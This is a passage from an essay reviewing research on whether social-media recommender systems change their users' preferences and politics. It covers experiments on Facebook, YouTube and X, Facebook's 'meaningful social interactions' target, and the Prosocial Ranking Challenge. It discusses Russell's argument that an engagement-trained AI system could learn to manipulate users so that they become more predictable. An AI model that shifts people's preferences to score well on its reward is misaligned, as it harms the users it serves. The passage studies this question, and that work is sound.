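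### Have deployed systems learned to do it?

Zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that present ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain might be too small to detect amid ordinary variation in behaviour, or far smaller than the gain from serving people's existing tastes. An algorithm might learn to recommend a new channel because the viewer will then watch its other videos, but this gives the viewer new information and need not change what they want.

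The point about noise is weaker for a very large platform. In the ten-round example, comparing a few dozen users would reveal the gain of 1.5 clicks. If the gain were a hundred times smaller, the comparison would take more than 300,000 users, which YouTube could easily supply. But someone must already have thought of the taste-changing sequence of recommendations to test it this way. A learning system has to find that sequence among an enormous number of possible ones, and the reward for it comes late, while a well-chosen video gets a click immediately.

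A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They become more extreme as a result, and the cycle continues. reallyeli guessed that training would select the same algorithm even if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people are. Another commenter, SamClarke, thought it was beside the point whether the system radicalizes people "intentionally", since Russell's argument requires only that changing users helps an algorithm score well in training. SamClarke is right about intention, but that leaves open whether training selected the algorithm because it changes users.

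Some platforms use long-horizon learning commercially. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend toward reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward over time, and cite work from YouTube and Meta that brought significant gains in practice. Flodorner, also commenting on the forum post, pointed to a paper in which Facebook used such a method to decide when to send notifications. The method allows for some planning, but Flodorner could not tell whether a myopic one would have done just as well. These examples show that some platforms have trained systems with an incentive to shift preferences, but not that the systems found a way to do so. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

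### Turning the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

The field experiments mostly test whether recommendations influence people at all. They also measure political attitudes, which are easier to survey than tastes in videos, but a person can come to want angrier posts without changing their mind about immigration.

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to switch a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their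 positions on issues or their affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the other).

Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* describes companion experiments from the same months. One removed reshared posts. Another showed people a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and this did not measurably change polarization either.

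This is evidence against a large, quickly reversible influence on politics. It is much weaker evidence about lasting influence, because the participants had used the ranked feeds before the experiment began. If those feeds had already changed someone's views, three months without them might not change the views back.

### YouTube and extremism

Critics most often locate the effect Russell describes on YouTube, and "rabbit hole" usually means a sequence of recommendations that grows steadily more extreme. Early evidence came from comments, in a study by Ribeiro and co-authors of more than 330,000 videos on 349 channels, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. People who had commented on moderately radical channels were later more likely to comment on "alt-right" ones, a label for a loose white-nationalist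 movement. Recommendations linked those channels, but none led directly from mainstream media to the alt-right. The data could not separate the algorithm's effect from what the commenters were looking for.

Later audits tried to separate the two, with mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarizes work by Ledwich and Zaitsev, who traced recommendations among 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral ones. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube did direct right-wing users toward ideologically extreme videos, although extremity increased only slightly along a sequence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, then switched them to moderate videos, and the recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier extremist viewing.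 Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* that Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the subject, wrote on X that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do.

Real viewers also reach extreme videos by other routes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in web-browsing records that views often came from links on other sites, and Chen and colleagues found that people who watched extremist channels tended to subscribe to them already. But Chen's data date from after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they cannot rule out that the earlier version, which Harris criticized, led viewers to extreme videos. Subscribers may also have first found those channels through recommendations.

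These studies concern what people see. Liu and colleagues tested how it affects them, in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. For half of the participants, two recommendations in each set shared the political slant of the video just watched and two opposed it. For the rest, three shared it and one opposed it. Participants answered questions on the issue a week before the session and immediately after it. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

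Moderately slanting the recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clearest effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and the opening video itself shifted moderates' opinions by more than that.

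The fourth experiment created an artificial rabbit hole because the researchers had found none in the real recommendations they collected, where extreme videos led on average to slightly milder ones. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. According to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, by CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory involved in the work, the escalating sequences did not make people more extreme.

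Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarize people. This seems fair for claims that YouTube quickly radicalizes large numbers of its users. But Russell's argument concerns gradual change under a system that gains from it over time, and one 23-minute session is closer to the start of such a process than to its result. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of exposure or on a small group of susceptible people.

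### Two experiments on X

Experiments on X have found clearer influence. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content in the feed. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. An AI model read the political posts in each person's feed and marked those that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisanship. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

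After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, people who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. The estimates are imprecise (the first could be as small as 0.15 or as large as 4.06), but the shifts were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Reducing exposure also lowered anger during scrolling by 5 points out of 100, although the emotional effects had gone by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

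This is good evidence that ranking can influence people, at least for a week, but it doesn't support the idea that influencing them in this way increases engagement. Neither change significantly altered how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, and the hostile posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones. Piccardi and colleagues did find that political posts in general drew more engagement than other posts, so a ranking tuned for engagement could amplify hostility by amplifying politics, a side effect that a myopic system can produce. A longer or larger experiment might still find that hostility slightly increases engagement.

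Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a longer experiment, which *Nature* published in 2026 as "The political effects of X's feed algorithm". As Costa explains in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved several political attitudes in a conservative direction by roughly 0.1 standard deviations. These users gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. Party identity and affective polarization did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no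 comparable effect.

The asymmetry may explain the earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and it led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. An experiment that only turns a ranking off can therefore miss earlier effects that persist. This explanation may not apply to Facebook, which is a different service and had a different algorithm in 2020, but finding no effect from turning a ranking off does not show that the ranking never had one.

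Of all this evidence, the new follows come closest to showing a preference shift, because people chose to keep receiving something they had not chosen before. But they may simply have discovered accounts that suited their existing tastes. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product. In his account, the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative content, and users then adjust whom they follow. A myopic system would produce the same pattern.

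Finding out whether a deployed system has learned to change its users requires examining the system's choices as well as the users' opinions. In the discussion of Russell's passage, reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm two items, one likely to get a click and another less likely to get one but more polarizing for those who do click. A system that gave up the immediate click because of what it gained later would be behaving as Russell describes. Zdgroff proposed testing users by letting one group use a recommender, keeping another group away from it, and then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group has become easier to predict. The experiments on Facebook, YouTube and X measured opinions, feelings and follows, but not predictability.

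## What could recommender systems optimize instead, and does it make people better off?

A company that stops maximizing engagement still has to put posts in some order. Showing the newest posts first is the simplest choice, but people saw more untrustworthy content when Facebook and Instagram feeds were ordered this way in 2020. Jonathan Stray has been looking for something better to optimize, first by studying what platforms had already tried and later by testing new rankings on thousands of people.

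### From well-being metrics to "values engineering"

Companies already set numerical targets for their managers and algorithms, and Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposed making well-being one of them. Researchers can measure it fairly well. A single question asking people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 gives similarly reliable results across cultures. Governments also track the condition of communities through figures such as voter turnout and the share of people who feel safe walking alone at night.

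In Stray's process, a company identifies the community its system affects and involves the members in choosing a measure. It then sets that measure as the target for a product team, an algorithm or both, and checks the results. Giving the team a target matters because a team judged on well-being might scrap personalized ranking altogether, which no ranking algorithm would do by itself. Stray doubted that giving users more control would be enough, because most people don't change their settings, and choices that suit each person can together be bad for the community.

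The following year Stray worked with Vendrov and Nixon, who had described engagement maximization as an alignment problem in 2019, and with Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) examined how large platforms had changed their recommenders to serve goals other than engagement. The researchers found that the platforms used a common method, which they called "values engineering". Designers first identify a concept, such as clickbait. They then collect examples that people have labelled and use them to train a classifier, a model that sorts new items into categories. Finally they adjust the ranking to show users less of the concept, or more if it is a good one.

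Fixing problems one at a time has worked for clickbait, but the fix often comes after the problem has spread. It can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a company that switches its target from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Stray and colleagues also worried that designers mostly notice problems that affect them and their friends, and judge those problems by their own moral views.

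They therefore proposed four directions for research: developing standard measures of how well a recommender serves human values, involving users and others in its design, building systems that learn values by interacting with people, and relying on judgments people make after reflection. For example, a platform could show users a summary of what they watched over the past month, give them time to think about it, and ask how well it matched their goals.

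A larger group from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC then compiled a list of values that recommenders might serve (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). They explained that a list of harms would not be enough, because a rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true stories a system should recommend. They also warned that values conflict. A platform that respects privacy will not try to infer that a user is ill, even if an early warning would help.

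### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried something like Stray's proposal. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. He cited research suggesting that contact with friends improves well-being, while passive scrolling can harm it. According to Stray's reconstruction of the system, Facebook surveyed thousands of people about which content they had found meaningful, then trained a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions.

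Stray had only public statements to work from. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, later described internal documents that showed how the company scored its success:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

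Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, ten long comments from people arguing under a post earned the same number of points as 300 likes. An angry-face emoji earned five times as many points as a like. Members of Facebook's integrity teams raised concerns that this would amplify anger, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

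According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and it feared that people would eventually stop using the site. By that standard the change worked, since the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

The effect on what people saw was worse. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts now did best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Peretti and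 the party had their own interests, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from the company's records, finding that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts.

The target failed because Facebook replaced well-being with social contact, then social contact with interactions that people called meaningful, and then those interactions with comments and reshares. Talking to friends may well be good for people, but a comment can also be an insult to a stranger. Publishers and political parties then learned to write posts that drew comments, which made comments an even worse sign of friendship.

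Facebook's staff saw the problem and proposed fixes. One was to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health content in the spring of 2020, but Zuckerberg would not extend it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the abbreviation for the new target). Facebook had introduced the target to improve well-being, but was now using it as a reason to reject changes that might have improved well-being. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

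A company spokesman said in response to the investigation that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, and the documents do not show that the ranking change polarized anyone. But they do include a direct test of whether it improved well-being, its stated purpose. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had gone without the new ranking for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

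### Signals other than engagement

Facebook was still optimizing for engagement, but with different weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the other options, following a day-long workshop with participants from seven major platforms and other organizations. Stray co-wrote it with the workshop's organizers. The review combines public evidence, including leaked documents, with participants' reports of private experiments that outsiders cannot check.

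The most direct alternative is to ask people whether a post was worth their time. Few users answer these surveys, so a platform trains a model to predict how the rest would answer. Five of the seven platforms did this, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in ranking as "far from pervasive". When Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

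But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in what people say. The models also draw partly on engagement data, so a survey-based ranking can bring back some of the errors it was meant to correct. The wording of the survey also matters, because most posts qualify as "worth your time". YouTube therefore offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

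Users can express their preferences more clearly through controls such as a "see less" button, but on most platforms only a few percent use any control other than following accounts. Defaults strongly affect what people choose. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Even rare complaints can be useful. Facebook trained a model on actions such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and using it in the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

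A platform can also use paid raters or classifiers to rate the quality of posts. When YouTube demoted "trashy" tabloid-style videos, watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above its earlier level. Facebook removed most of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

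This suggests that companies have a commercial reason to care about quality. It also shows how they can miss it, since they typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. Even a team that tested Facebook's quality terms for a month would have concluded that they reduced activity. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* adds that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

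Long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, would be a better business target than clicks. But a company cannot easily rank individual posts by it, because no single post determines whether someone is still a user next year. Finding out which signals predict retention takes many large, long experiments. Companies get engagement data from almost every visit, and ranking by engagement does bring people back. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others.

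Former platform employees writing in Lawfare have a point when they say that companies do not optimize for engagement alone. Companies add quality ratings and surveys to rankings that are still based mainly on predicted engagement. Retention also differs from well-being, since a person who keeps trying and failing to quit counts as retained.

Cunningham and colleagues thought surveys and better quality ratings were the most promising next steps, but did not promise large benefits. Changes to ranking usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform's summary was that "a narrow scope works". For example, platforms can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but making teenagers happier is much harder.

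### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray then ran a competition for better rankings, judged by a panel of academics, and tested the winners without the platforms' help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Three of the rankings came from the competition, and the organizers chose the other two, which are listed first in the table.

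| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value |
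| Add News | Inserted news on the user's topics from 95 credible, politically varied sources |

Participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to the researchers' server, which reordered, added or removed posts and returned the result. The server returned the control group's feeds unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers.

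About 17,000 people installed it and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the five rankings. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, equivalent to about two and a half years of the long-run increase in the United States. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

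The effect is very small, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong. The researchers had ten primary outcomes and used the usual 5% threshold for polarization, so one such result could arise by chance. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, although dropout did not differ between the groups. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a comparable reduction on X. Only Add News (−0.044 SD) and the ranking that also demoted toxic posts (−0.042 SD) had significant effects individually, but the experiment was too small to show that they were better than the rest.

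Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, all changes of less than 23 seconds. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. That seems right for X, but Facebook and Reddit lost a little use. The extra time on X is not obviously good for users.

Participants did not report being better off either. Their ratings of their experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD, mostly among those who received Add News or Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant. Well-being, empathy toward other groups and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Knowledge of the news did not either, even among people whose feeds contained up to 15% news.

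Stray and his co-authors expect polarization to fall more if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. They give three reasons. People mostly use social media on their phones, where the extension did not work, so participants saw the new ranking for only part of their time online. Less polarized users may also share less polarizing posts, which would affect their friends. And if constructive posts reached more people, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write them.

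The experiment tested none of these. Separate research supports the second, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot measure what happens when all their friends have the new ranking too. The third is plausible because Facebook's change in 2018 led publishers and political parties to change their posts, but for the same reason writers could learn to satisfy the classifier without being constructive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that several team members are now building GreenEarth, a system that will offer such feeds to users of the social network Bluesky. GreenEarth would allow a test on phones, but because people will choose their own feeds, it will not show what happens when a platform changes the default for everyone.

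### When improvements backfire

Three members of the Challenge team also worked on *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with a more troubling result. For six weeks, a similar extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic. Some of the control group saw everything, and the rest had a similar amount of content hidden at random.

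Among people who had toxic content hidden from their feeds, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so disruption of the feed does not explain the result. The findings were similar in two rounds of the experiment, one during the 2024 election campaign and one in 2025.

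The researchers think that filtering cut people off from one another. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts. Someone who no longer sees a friend's furious post about an election doesn't learn that the friend is furious. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first round's main follow-up survey. The main result also needs replication, since the analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled.

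This finding does not contradict the Challenge, which found no change in well-being. Only one of the Challenge's five rankings demoted toxic posts, and it moved them down the feed without hiding them. Because hateful posts can also lead to violence against other people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest that platforms put warnings on toxic posts, let users decide whether to look, and treat posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

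A campaign to get people to go to bed backfired in another way on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a week of the campaign in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random tenth of users, until each of those users had received one of the videos.

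Late-night use rose by 14.75% in this group and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Users who never opened the app at night showed no change, as we would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the mistake until the campaign provided it. Feeds then shifted toward celebrity entertainment and subjects popular with the same audience, such as games and anime, and away from subjects like books and current affairs. The shift outlasted the campaign, which is good evidence that the system had changed. Users also played more of what it recommended in almost every category. Better matching could explain this,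 but so could a change in the users.

The researchers describe the outcome as a better match between users and videos. The match was better by the platform's measure, but the campaign was meant to promote sleep. The platform had added a message about well-being to a system that still learned from watch time, and the system used people's responses to keep them watching.

### Who decides what counts as well-being?

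The sleep campaign had an uncontroversial aim, but the Challenge's is easier to dispute because participants ended up less attached to their own party as well as less hostile to the other. A committed party member might not call that an improvement. Academics chose the outcome and judged the rankings, and nobody asked the participants whether they wanted this change.

The people who write survey questions keep much of the power over such decisions, even though users seem to be making them. Facebook has asked people whether posts are "good for the world". Former employees say the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

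Since 2020, Stray has argued that the people affected should help decide what recommender systems optimize. His example is a food charity whose donors, drivers, recipients and staff helped researchers build models of their preferences, such as how to weigh a driver's travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty. The researchers then used the models to vote on where each donation should go. Stray and colleagues report that donations were better distributed and that people thought the results fairer. But the participants belonged to one organisation with a common purpose, and no large platform has yet shown that the method works for millions of strangers who disagree about politics.

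The 2022 list of values came from earlier compilations and from about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Stray and colleagues did not claim the list was universal, and they left open how to settle conflicts between values. They give the example of a user who seems to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. For this user, the European Commission's demand that TikTok follow users' explicit wishes would conflict with the Commission's aim of preventing harmful runs of videos.
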